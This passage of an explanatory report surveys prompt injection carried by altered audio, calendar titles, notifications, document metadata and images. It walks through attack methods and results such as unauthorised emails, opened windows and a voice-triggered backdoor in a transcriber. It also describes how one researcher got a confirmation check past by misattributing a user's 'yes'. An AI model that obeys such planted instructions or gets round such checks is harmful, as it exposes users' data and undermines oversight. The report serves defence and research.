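These over-the-air rates are high, but in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was within 20 centimetres of the recording laptop. The researchers also had the parameters of every transcriber they attacked, and they leave open whether the sounds would work on commercial services. Listeners rated the sounds 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 4.1 for real background noises, so someone in a quiet office might well notice an odd sound, but wouldn't hear words in it.

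Two demonstrations showed the false words affecting other software. In one, a user asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The sound added an instruction to answer wrongly, and the assistant named Albuquerque. In the other, an open-source notetaker called Meetily recorded a sample meeting, and the sound inserted a sentence cancelling the following week's meeting. The cancellation appeared in the summary, although nobody had mentioned one. With only one example of each, the demonstrations show that a false phrase can affect the output of other software, but not how often it would.

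Zoom was also transcribing the conversation during the voice assistant demonstration, and its transcript did not contain the added instruction. A company could run two different transcribers and treat differences between their transcripts as a warning sign. However, accents, names and noise also cause transcripts to differ, and an attacker might find a sound that misleads both transcribers.

### Recordings that redirect a direct model

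An attacker can control the answer of a model that processes audio directly, without a transcript, by altering the sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a third party who can change a recording but cannot see or affect what the user asks about it. Their attack, AudioHijack, makes changes that resemble natural echo and cause the model to begin its answer with the attacker's instruction. The model then tends to follow that instruction as if the user had given it.

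The attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and many companies publish their models' parameters. On 13 direct models, the attack produced the intended misbehaviour in 79% to 96% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers tested it with user requests they had not used to prepare the recordings. Some recordings made a model refuse ordinary requests or give false information. Others made it download a file, or look up the user's calendar and email the contents to someone else.

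Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial voice models from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The recordings caused unauthorised tool use in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. But the researchers had selected recordings that already worked on their own copies of related models, so an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often. They informed both companies.

They submitted the recordings as files and did not play them through a loudspeaker or test a finished product such as a phone. The claim that people cannot perceive the changes also needs some caution, because it rests on calculated measures of sound quality, with no listening test. Those measures compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original rather than the original itself.

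Meetings are also longer than the recordings in most of these tests. When Chen and colleagues placed 15 seconds of altered sound in a longer recording, the attack's success rate on one small model fell from 97% with one minute of audio to 58% with ten. Altering a longer section recovered much of the loss. An hour-long meeting may be a harder target, but the researchers did not test recordings longer than ten minutes.

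### Attacks during live speech

An attacker near the user may have to compete with the user's voice. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed injected commands with a user's speech and tested 11 direct models with simulated tools. They used ten kinds of sound, including ultrasound, distorted speech and clear speech in a foreign language. A language model helped judge the results. On average, the models followed the injected command 49% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69%.

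Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but it correctly carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model can appear to resist attacks because it understands requests poorly in general, so an attack success rate means little without the success rate for ordinary requests.

The foreign-language commands worked 72% of the time on average. They are audible speech that the model interprets correctly, but like altered sound, they can hide an instruction from a user who doesn't know the language. In tests with 20 volunteers and a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, participants often noticed such speech without understanding it. They rarely noticed the ultrasonic commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of those. In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location with the attacker. Liu,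 Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies but do not claim that any company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

Some attackers may want only to spoil the transcript. Researchers measure the damage by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words a transcriber substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used software to process the first few seconds of a sentence and a language model to predict what would come next, then calculated noise to disrupt the next three seconds. On audiobook recordings, this raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used transcriber, from about 2% to 35.6%.

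That figure assumes that the software can produce the noise instantly, but it took 0.6 seconds on average on the researchers' own equipment. With delays of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, and predicting the speaker's words helped much less. Averaged over the four lengths of opening speech tested, the error rate with a half-second delay was 19.2% with the language model and 17.1% without it.

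The noise had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues worked only with recordings and left loudspeaker tests and defences to later research. Their attack also doesn't let an attacker choose which wrong words appear in the transcript. An attacker might remove the figure the supplier agreed to on the call, but could not reliably replace it with another.

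### Detecting altered sound

Warning the model with examples of attacks in its prompt lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to compare its answer with the user's request detected only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. This check worked better for blatant misbehaviour than for polite refusals, which can look like normal answers.

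Chen and colleagues had more success with a detector that measures how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. It found 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Against an attack designed to evade it, these figures fell to 69% and 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by at most ten percentage points. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a model through an API usually could not run it.

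Liu, Li and colleagues instead tried to separate the voices before the sound reached the model. Their software splits the recording into two tracks, checks whether the same person is speaking on both, and transcribes the quieter one. If that track has a different speaker and contains meaningful words, the software blocks the request. This lowered the success rate of one kind of ultrasonic attack from 82% to 34%, and that of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%.

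The defence also blocked harmless requests when other people were talking. It blocked none of 200 requests with the background noise of a public station, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room. It therefore suits a phone in the street much better than a notetaker, which is meant to record several people.

### Speaking for the summariser

A participant can also influence the notes without any special sound. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (October 2025) predicted that people would start wording their remarks for the software that writes the summary. They called this AI summarisation optimisation, after the search-engine optimisation that websites use to rank higher. A speaker might call a point the main takeaway, repeat it, and raise it early in the meeting or when the subject changes. On the call about the disputed bill, the supplier could call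 the delay the key issue and mention the overcharge only once.

Evron and Schneier support this argument with research showing that summarising models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a text and to sentences that resemble a summary. The research makes their prediction plausible, but they report no test on real meetings and no case in which someone changed a company's decision this way. The Meetily demonstration doesn't provide this evidence, because it used an artificial sound to insert a false sentence.

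Manipulation is also hard to define. Good chairs already announce decisions clearly and repeat them at the end, which improves the notes. Evron and Schneier suggest that summarisers could discount stock phrases, give repeated points less weight, label each statement with its source, or weight contributions by the speaker's role. But discounting phrases such as "action item" would lose real tasks, and weighting by role could play down a junior employee's correct objection. Labelling the source seems the most useful, since it would show that only the supplier had called the delay the key issue.

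The participants can also correct the summary while they still remember the meeting. The payment assistant that reads the summary a week later has no memory of the meeting, so an uncorrected error becomes more dangerous with time.

### Video transcripts

An assistant that summarises an online video often works from a transcript, and everything in the video comes from someone other than the user. The assistant should treat anything said in the video only as content, even if it addresses AI assistants directly. Chen and colleagues list online videos among the places where an attacker could put altered sound, and Liu, Innuganti and Yan suggest that their sounds could be part of ordinary media. Both ideas are plausible extensions of the experiments, but neither group tested a video platform.

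A simpler possible attack uses captions, which many platforms let the uploader supply as a separate text file. If an assistant reads that file instead of transcribing the sound, it may receive words that nobody in the video speaks, much as the extracted text of a split-view PDF differs from the rendered page. This is an inference from how captions work, not an experimental result. A developer could check for a mismatch by comparing the captions with a fresh transcript.

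### Who spoke and who may decide

The payment assistant would be safer if its notes reliably showed who said what. But a speaker's name does not show whether they had the authority to change an account number, and voice recognition is not firm proof of identity because attackers can replay or clone a voice. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security for audio agents, found few defences that connect the source of a sound, the person it addresses, the user's authority and permission for the resulting action.

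Plain transcripts also make a compromised transcriber hard to detect. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker tampered with the transcriber during training, which requires much more access than playing a sound. The altered version of Whisper added a money-transfer instruction to the transcripts of about 93% of clips of one chosen person. It did so for fewer than 2% of clips of other people. Four commercial language models then made the transfer in 48% to 82% of simulated runs that contained the instruction. Nothing in the transcript showed that a particular voice had triggered the addition. Further training on clean recordings removed the hidden behaviour.

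In that experiment, the transcript reached the language model as the user's own message, which gave the false instruction the user's authority. A developer can avoid this for recordings, because the application can distinguish sound from the user's live microphone from sound in an uploaded file, a video or another participant's connection. It can label each transcript with its source and never present recorded speech as a request from the user. Labels do not help when one microphone picks up both the user and a nearby loudspeaker, because the software must first separate the voices.

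Some experimental evidence supports getting the user's confirmation before a model acts. The AudioHijack attack made Ultravox read the calendar and email its contents 95% of the time, but worked only 59% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Chen and colleagues found that Voxtral-Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email. It still sent the email in most trials because confirmation was left to the model.

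A rule outside the model would be more dependable. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tested how well language models decide whether to carry out spoken commands in a car, using 202 scenarios. Every model sometimes approved a command it should have refused, and the study concluded that separate software must check permissions and the vehicle's state before the car acts.

A payment assistant should ask for confirmation on the screen and show the payee and account number, because a spoken "yes" goes through the same microphone as an attack. Frequent requests would annoy people and teach them to approve without reading, so they are best kept for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

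## Metadata, calendar entries and other short fields

The supplier's video call about the disputed bill probably began as a calendar invitation. The supplier may have written its title, description and guest list. These fields are metadata, which is data that describes other content. Other examples are file names, photo tags, sender names and alternative text, which screen readers read aloud in place of a picture. When an application passes metadata to a language model, the metadata becomes part of the same input as everything else, even though people tend to treat it as labels.

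### How a field joins the model's input

When a user asks an assistant about their calendar, software fetches the matching events, writes their fields out as lines of text and adds them to the main model's input. This software is a preprocessing component too, although it does little more than copy and join text. The output may keep field names such as "title" or "description", but these do not show who wrote each field, so the user's own dentist appointment and a stranger's invitation can appear in the same format. Many platforms add uploaded files to the prompt in much the same way, according to *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025).

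Researchers have documented several fields that carry outsiders' text into AI systems. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through event titles and email subjects. The security company Miggo used an event's description, and SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) used phone notifications. Li traced hidden fields through the software that extracts text from Office files. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found instructions to AI systems in the metadata of public web pages.

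| Field | Who can write it | Does the user normally see it? | When it reaches the model | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event title | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepts | Yes, in the calendar | When the user asks about upcoming events | Nassi and colleagues |
| Event description | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepts | Only after opening the event | When the user asks about their schedule | Miggo |
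| Email subject | Anyone who knows the address | Yes, in the inbox | When the user asks about recent emails | Nassi and colleagues |
| Notification text | Anyone who can send the phone a message | Yes, but often not while using the assistant by voice | When the user asks the assistant to read notifications | SafeBreach |
| Alternative text, shape names and speaker notes in a presentation | Whoever made or edited the file | No, the slide show leaves them out | When a parser that reads these fields extracts the file | Li |
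| Descriptive tags and link-preview data in a web page | Usually whoever runs the site | No | When software passes on the page's code as well as its visible text | *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* |

Half of these fields are visible to users, but this offers limited protection because people often ask an assistant about their inbox or calendar to avoid looking at it themselves.

### Event titles that control other applications

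Nassi and colleagues planted text in invitations and emails sent to their own accounts, then asked the assistants ordinary questions about these messages. The text made Gemini delete a calendar event, open the windows and turn on the boiler in a connected home, and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. It also made Gemini send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

Google had designed the assistant to prevent one part from taking over another. A central model planned the work and called specialised agents for the calendar, email and home devices. The agents could not call each other, and each returned only its output to the central model. But when the user asked for upcoming events, the calendar agent's output included their titles, so the attacker's words reached the central model, which could call all the other agents.

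Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios. They took one of these, planting disinformation in the assistant's long-term memory, from another researcher's earlier work. For phishing and a self-spreading worm, they mostly reason from the results of the other attacks. They also list the names of shared files as an entry point, although the attacks they describe in detail start from an event title or an email subject.

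The researchers rated the risk of each threat but don't report how many attack attempts worked. They adapted a car security standard that combines a threat's impact with its likelihood, and calculated likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. A typical attack averages 2.5 on the ratings they describe, which counts as "very likely", meaning that it is easy to attempt. They rate 73% of the threats as high to critical, although their list puts ten of 14, or 71%, in that range.

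The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requesting confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injected instructions. It said it had checked these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, but gave no figures. Google also called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

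### Private meetings copied into a new event

Miggo's attack used the description field of an invitation and had no visible effect until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It told the user only that the time was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

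The data never had to leave the calendar, so a defence that looks for suspicious links would have had nothing to block. Google had deployed a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack. Miggo attributes this to the prompt's wording, which resembled a request a user might make.

Miggo describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate. Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the flaw before SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported it on 19 January. Miggo's account does not explain what Google changed.

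### Notifications read aloud

Or Yair of SafeBreach, who had worked on the invitation attacks, then looked for a way past Google's new defences. On Android phones, Gemini could read out notifications, and any application that receives messages can produce one. Yair used this to make the assistant announce a fake message that seemed to come from a real contact. The attacker did not need to know the contact's name, because the assistant could take a name from the other notifications.

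A false message may be the most worrying result for an accounts department, because it can mislead someone without the assistant taking any action. A clerk who hears while driving that the manager wants an invoice paid today cannot easily check the screen.

Yair also got Gemini to open windows and start a video call again. His earlier technique now failed every time, apparently because a new check compared the user's latest reply with what the assistant had just asked. He got past it by making the check treat the user's "yes" as the answer to one question when the user meant it for another. The same method made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read out recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a notification on a phone could affect the assistant on other devices.

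The evidence is again a set of recorded demonstrations without a success rate. SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) noted that SafeBreach lists no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a software flaw.

### Why delay matters

A sender's text can sit in a calendar or inbox for weeks before a model reads it. A mail server may check an invitation for spam and malware when it arrives, but the model doesn't read it until the user asks the assistant an innocent question. The attacker doesn't have to be present or choose the moment. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it needs the user to do something, but only something most people do several times a day.

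Delay also makes an attack harder to trace. If the windows open after a question about Tuesday's meetings, few people would suspect an invitation they received last month. Mailboxes also contain messages that arrived before the latest classifier, so developers have to run an improved classifier when the assistant reads a field, or use it to rescan old entries.

Planted text on the web can last much longer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* started with pages that contained such text in October 2025 and looked for archived copies from a year earlier. Of the 8,620 pages with an archived copy, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Not all of these pages were hostile, and most of the text was outside the metadata fields discussed here, but the figure gives some idea of how long planted instructions can stay online.

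Nassi and colleagues warn about assistants that summarise notifications as they arrive, because an attack on one would not have to wait for the user to ask a question.

### Metadata in documents, web pages and photographs

A hidden field can matter only if the software passes it on. Li placed marked text in many parts of Office files and checked which of it ten extractors returned. For PowerPoint files, Microsoft's markitdown returned nine kinds of text that a slide show does not display, including alternative text, shape names and speaker notes, while Docling returned four. Two assistants that use different extractors can therefore receive quite different amounts of hidden text from the same presentation.

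Li also tested whether hidden text changed the answers of finished products. The test file was a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text and a false vendor approval in the alternative text of a drawing. Five of eight assistants and coding agents repeated false information in all ten trials. ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never did, and Claude Code did twice. Both claims were in the same file, so the result does not show how much harm the alternative text would do by itself.

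There is less evidence about document properties such as a PDF's author, subject and keywords. Liu and Ming list metadata among the places where earlier attacks hid instructions, and *IntraGuard* (2026), a study of AI use in peer review, also mentions metadata fields. Neither gives a success rate for attacks through metadata. The rate would depend heavily on the parser, since one that returns only the body of a document would discard the hidden instructions by accident.

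For the web, there is better evidence of where instructions are placed than of what effect they have. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 15,387 injections, of which 221 were in page titles and descriptive tags. Many of these were in the data that messaging and social media services use to build link previews, so they could reach a model that never opened the page. Another 1,996 were in structured data, which sites provide mainly for search engines.

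The study then had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with the page's code. The researchers think the code helped by showing that the text was hidden. This supports keeping some record of where text came from, though the study didn't test metadata alone. Converting a page to plain text usually discards descriptive tags and alternative text, so much of the effect probably came from hidden text in the body.

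A photograph can carry EXIF tags, which record details such as the camera, time and location and have room for written comments. Anthropic tells developers that Claude does not parse or receive any metadata from images, so an instruction in a tag should not reach Claude through the image itself. The instruction could still reach it if an application reads the tags and adds them to the prompt as text, or if a coding agent runs a program to inspect the file.

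Filters also vary in whether they read metadata. Sightengine's *Do you use image metadata to moderate images?* says the company's moderation service examines only pixel values and ignores file names and EXIF data, because anyone can change them. This is a sensible way to judge what a picture shows, but if the application then passes the file name to the main model, the service has not checked that text. It is unclear how often real products do this. The sources on photo tags describe how individual services behave and report no measured attacks.

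### Allow-lists, length limits and types

Developers can restrict a short field more tightly than a whole document because they know what the field is for. The simplest measure is an allow-list, which passes on only the fields that a task needs. Software can answer "Am I free on Saturday?" from start and end times. If Gemini had received only those, Miggo's description would not have reached it. But an allow-list would not have stopped the attacks through event titles, because the user had asked what the events were, and answering that requires the titles.

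Li's defence, Prism, works much like an allow-list of what a person can see. In Word and Excel test files, it blocked all 17 kinds of hidden text, and it kept all ten kinds of visible text in the Word files. Its fast method does not yet cover the contents of PowerPoint files, where extractors exposed the most hidden fields. Dropping alternative text also removes descriptions meant for people who can't see the pictures.

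Length limits are easy to impose, since an event title rarely needs more than a line, but none of the three reports on Gemini tests such a limit. A false statement about a new bank account would fit within any limit that left the field useful.

Type limits are firmer, because a date field that accepts only dates cannot contain an instruction. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text field that names the source of each observation, and none of the numbers. The attacker might gain this control by breaking into an upstream system or simply by registering a data source. A developer could close this route by replacing the free text with a code from a fixed list, but an attacker who controlled the source itself could still send false numbers.

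Users can restrict who can add entries to their calendars. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The known-senders setting would keep out strangers, but probably not a supplier who emails the accounts department every month.

### Showing what the assistant read and asking before it acts

Assistants could show which entries they read and who wrote them. For phones, Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes real-time indicators and activity logs that let users see what the assistant is doing. In Miggo's example, a log might have led the user to the new event, but only after the attacker could read it. A display is little use to someone listening while driving. The display also has to match what the model received, which it did not in one of the products Trail of Bits tested with pictures.

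Asking the user to confirm an action can prevent harm, but SafeBreach's attack shows that it matters how the question is written. If the assistant writes it, an attacker who influences the wording can influence what the user appears to approve. Ordinary software should generate the question from the proposed action, so that the user sees "Open the bedroom window?" whatever the conversation has been about.

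Nassi and colleagues also suggest comparing the assistant's actions with those in a simulated session that leaves out the outside data, and checking with the user if the two differ. For example, a request to list Tuesday's meetings should not open a window, whether or not that data is included. They estimate that combining this comparison with confirmation, separate agents and simple input and output rules would lower the average likelihood score to 7/6 (about 1.17), just below the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely".

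The estimate assumes that an attacker would need several months, a cluster of specialised processors and detailed knowledge of the defences. Less than two months after Google's statement of June 2025, Yair reported a way past its defences. He had worked out the relevant check by trial and error. Google had not deployed the same combination of measures, so this doesn't directly refute the estimate, but it is a good reason to test such defences against an adaptive attacker before relying on the score.

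## Why the same instruction is obeyed more often as text

Models tend to obey an instruction less when it appears in a screenshot or recording than when the same words arrive as text. This difference is called the modality gap. Event titles, notifications and extracted invoices all reach the main model as text, the same form as the user's own request. OCR software and transcribers turn pictures and sound into text, so they may give a stranger's instruction more influence than it had in the original file.

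### Two instructions that conflict

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The researchers typed one instruction, put the other in an image and sent both in one message. They varied which instruction was typed and whether the text or the image came first. Each of six models received 420 of these messages.

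When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, all six models followed the typed one more often. The preference was weakest in Claude Haiku 4.5, at about two to one, and strongest in Kimi-K2.6, at about 300 to one. With only 420 messages, a ratio that high means Kimi followed the image about once, so the figure is not precise. When an instruction came alone, every model followed it nearly every time in either form, so the models could evidently read instructions in images and act on them.

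### How training could produce the gap

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to the way companies turn a language model into an assistant. A base model mainly continues text, so developers train it further on written requests paired with good responses to make it follow instructions. When training includes pictures or speech, the model usually learns to describe the pictures, answer questions about them, or transcribe the speech. It is therefore trained extensively to act on typed commands but very little to act on commands in a photograph.

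To test this explanation, the researchers compared four open base models with their instruction-trained versions, using documents that contained planted instructions. When the document arrived as text, attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 69.0% of the time in the trained version and 2.4% in the base version. When it arrived as an image, the rates were 4.8% and 0%. The other three models differed in the same direction. But the base version of InternVL3.5-38B already obeyed 50.0% of the text attacks and only 2.4% of the image attacks, so something other than instruction training must have produced most of its gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the comparison supports the claim that instruction training widens the gap, but not the claim that the gap depends on it.

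They then tried to narrow the gap by training three open models to follow 12,379 ordinary instructions rendered as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. This is better evidence for the explanation because the researchers made the change themselves. But they did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise could have occurred because the models became more likely to follow instructions in any form.

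If the explanation is right, the gap could shrink as companies improve their models. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots has to act on some of the text it sees, and training it to do so could make it more likely to follow instructions in images generally. Developers also want models to answer equally well whether a question is given as text or as an image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Text as Images* that open models did much worse when the question was printed in the picture, and that training on such pictures recovered much of the loss. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), models are far less likely to reason step by step when text is given as an image, and further training on images closed the performance gap. Both studies concern the quality of answers, but the training they recommend resembles the training that made Zhang and colleagues' models easier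 to attack.

### The same gap in speech

Zhang and colleagues also turned documents into synthetic speech and gave it to two audio models without a transcript. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The Qwen comparison is inexact because the model's API rejected one of the seven attack wordings before the text reached the model. The researchers present the audio version as a proof of concept and do not recommend deploying it.

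A test with conflicting facts gave a similar result. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recording and a transcript that differed in one detail, such as the number of cats, and told them to answer from the recording. GPT-4o followed the false transcript 23.2% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 16.6%. When Billa replaced the recording with a correct transcript, so the models compared two texts, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.6% respectively.

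The same spoken words had more influence on these models once a transcriber had turned them into text. However, the models are old, and preferring typed facts is different from obeying typed commands.

### Drawing untrusted text as an image

Zhang and colleagues used this gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Before the main model reads a document or a tool's output, the software around the model converts the text into an image. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The software usually cannot tell which tool outputs contain a stranger's words, so it converts all of them. It doesn't remove or rewrite anything, so the model can still answer questions about the content. An attacker can imitate a written marker that separates trusted text from untrusted text, but cannot turn the image back into text by writing something in it.

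The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, a model answers questions about a document, such as an email or a CV, that contains an instruction to use a tool, for example to transfer money. The attack succeeds if the model calls that tool at all. In AgentDojo, an agent works on a task in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace and finds a planted instruction in a tool's output. The attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal exactly, including details such as the account number.

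Across seven fixed attack wordings, presenting the instruction as an image instead of text never raised the attack success rate and usually lowered it. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75.0% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks even as text.

Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so Zhang and colleagues also used adaptive ones. One program learned short additions to an attack by trial and error, and an AI agent rewrote whole attacks based on how earlier versions had done. Seven human experts, who could see the model's answers and tool calls, spent a total of 144 hours attacking the AgentDojo bank, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three methods, tried every one on six models, and counted a test case as broken if any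 attack worked.

| Model | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo, text → image | Pooled adaptive attacks on the AgentDojo bank, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

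Pictionary helped most with models that were easy to attack through text but much harder to attack through images. Under adaptive attack, it improved the results of the two strongest models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by about one test case each. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got almost no protection. On DirectInject, where all the attacks were automated, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 10.7% for Haiku 4.5.

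The 97.6% for Haiku 4.5 needs some caution because it comes from AgentDojo tests in which the researchers prompted the model to act without asking for clarification. Under the default prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, partly because the model often put off financial actions when the details were unclear.

### What the images cost

Pictionary suits some kinds of work better than others. On 164 customer-service tasks, drawing every tool output as an image lowered three models' success rates by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems to fix, Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either text or images, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

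To change a line of code, these agents have to quote it exactly, so one misread character makes the edit fail. For Haiku, the share of edits that failed because the quoted text didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Haiku could retry failed edits, which is presumably why its overall success fell much less.

Invoices also contain strings that must be transcribed exactly. When Haiku transcribed pages from AgentDojo, it got 99.4% of all words right, but only 92.7% of those containing digits or the symbols used in email and web addresses. Many of the ten models' errors involved long runs of digits, such as a miscounted row of zeros. A payment assistant that reads account numbers from an image should therefore compare them with the company's own records.

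Images also cost more to process. In six combinations of model and benchmark, Pictionary raised the total API cost by about 26% to 55%.

### Which instructions still work from an image

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of planted instruction separately. They gave six models 191 English documents, each with a question, both as text and as page images. The planted instructions told the model to add a marker after its answer, to put the answer in a particular format with the marker, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. In every case, the developer's instructions told the model to treat the document as untrusted.

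| Model | Add a marker, text → image | Change the format, text → image | Replace the answer, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0.00% | 72.12% → 0.00% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0.00% | 5.11% → 0.00% | 0.93% → 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
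| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0.00% |

The images lowered the first two rates for every model, but Qwen still replaced its answer in 78% of cases. A developer who tested Qwen only with added markers would have concluded that the images protected it well. Gemini had the opposite weakness. It often added markers when the instruction was in an image but almost never replaced its answer.

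The protection also depended on how the pages were rendered and on the position and wording of the instruction. Changes in rendering could raise the rate at which Qwen followed a replacement instruction by more than 25 percentage points. Developers can choose a rendering that makes planted instructions less effective, but with the least legible pages, Qwen's score on honest questions fell from 48.72 to 42.21 out of 100.

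Most of these tests gave the attacker one attempt per document. In another test, Liu and colleagues allowed up to eight and presented the instructions differently. Qwen's rate for added markers was 37.37 percentage points lower with images than with text after one attempt, but only 3.33 points lower after eight. Gemini showed much the same pattern for markers and formatting, while GPT-5-nano remained clearly harder to attack through images. A supplier who sends an invoice every month has many chances to try new wording, so a low success rate for one attempt may understate the risk.

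Using images instead of text reduced accuracy little on ordinary questions, but some models did worse on questions that required combining two parts of a document, such as whether an invoice matches the terms on another page. On these questions, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text and GPT-5-nano's was 89%, while Haiku, Gemini and GLM did no worse with images.

### Reading an instruction without following it

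An attack in an image could fail because the model cannot read the text. To check, Liu and colleagues asked three of the models to transcribe the planted passages and, separately, to identify the requested action. When marker and formatting instructions appeared in images, Gemini did both tasks correctly in more than 90% of cases but followed the instructions in only 38% and 58%, respectively. GPT-5-nano transcribed and identified more than half of them but followed none.

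In another test, the page stayed the same while the user's typed message either prohibited or permitted the requested operation. Gemini carried out few of the marker and formatting instructions in the images when the user prohibited them, but every one when the user permitted them. Qwen's rates also rose markedly with permission. The models could already read many of the instructions, and the user's permission changed whether they acted on them.

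Liu and colleagues prevented the rest of Qwen's input, and its answer, from drawing on the tokens of the planted instruction. With text, this lowered the success rate for added markers from 90.63% to 0%. With images, blocking the squares that contained the instruction lowered it only from 53.13% to 46.88%, and it reached zero only when they blocked the whole page. The vision encoder had already spread information about the instruction to other squares. A defence that finds a suspicious sentence in an image would therefore have to erase it from the image before the encoder runs, at least for a model like Qwen.

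### OCR can restore obedience

Liu and colleagues then ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the transcripts as text. They used the marker and formatting attacks on 89 documents. Qwen carried out the planted instruction in 1.11% of cases when given the page image, 41.80% when given the OCR transcript, and 70.96% when given the original text.

OCR errors explain little of why the instruction was obeyed less often in the transcripts than in the original text. Correcting the errors in the planted instruction raised the rate of obedience by only about three percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Something else about the transcripts, perhaps their loss of layout, may have made them less effective.

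This is direct evidence that a preprocessing component can restore the influence an instruction loses as an image, but it comes from one fairly small open model and two kinds of harmless instruction. The direction of the effect probably holds more widely, because an OCR transcript is text and other models also obeyed text more, but the size will vary. Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed at most about 5% of the attacks even in their original text, so OCR could restore very little. Qwen already obeyed most of the answer-replacement images, which left less for OCR to add.

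Captioning may work similarly. GPT-4o's own captions nearly doubled the attack success rate in Wu and colleagues' shopping experiment, although that experiment was not designed to test the modality gap.

### Why images can still help jailbreaks

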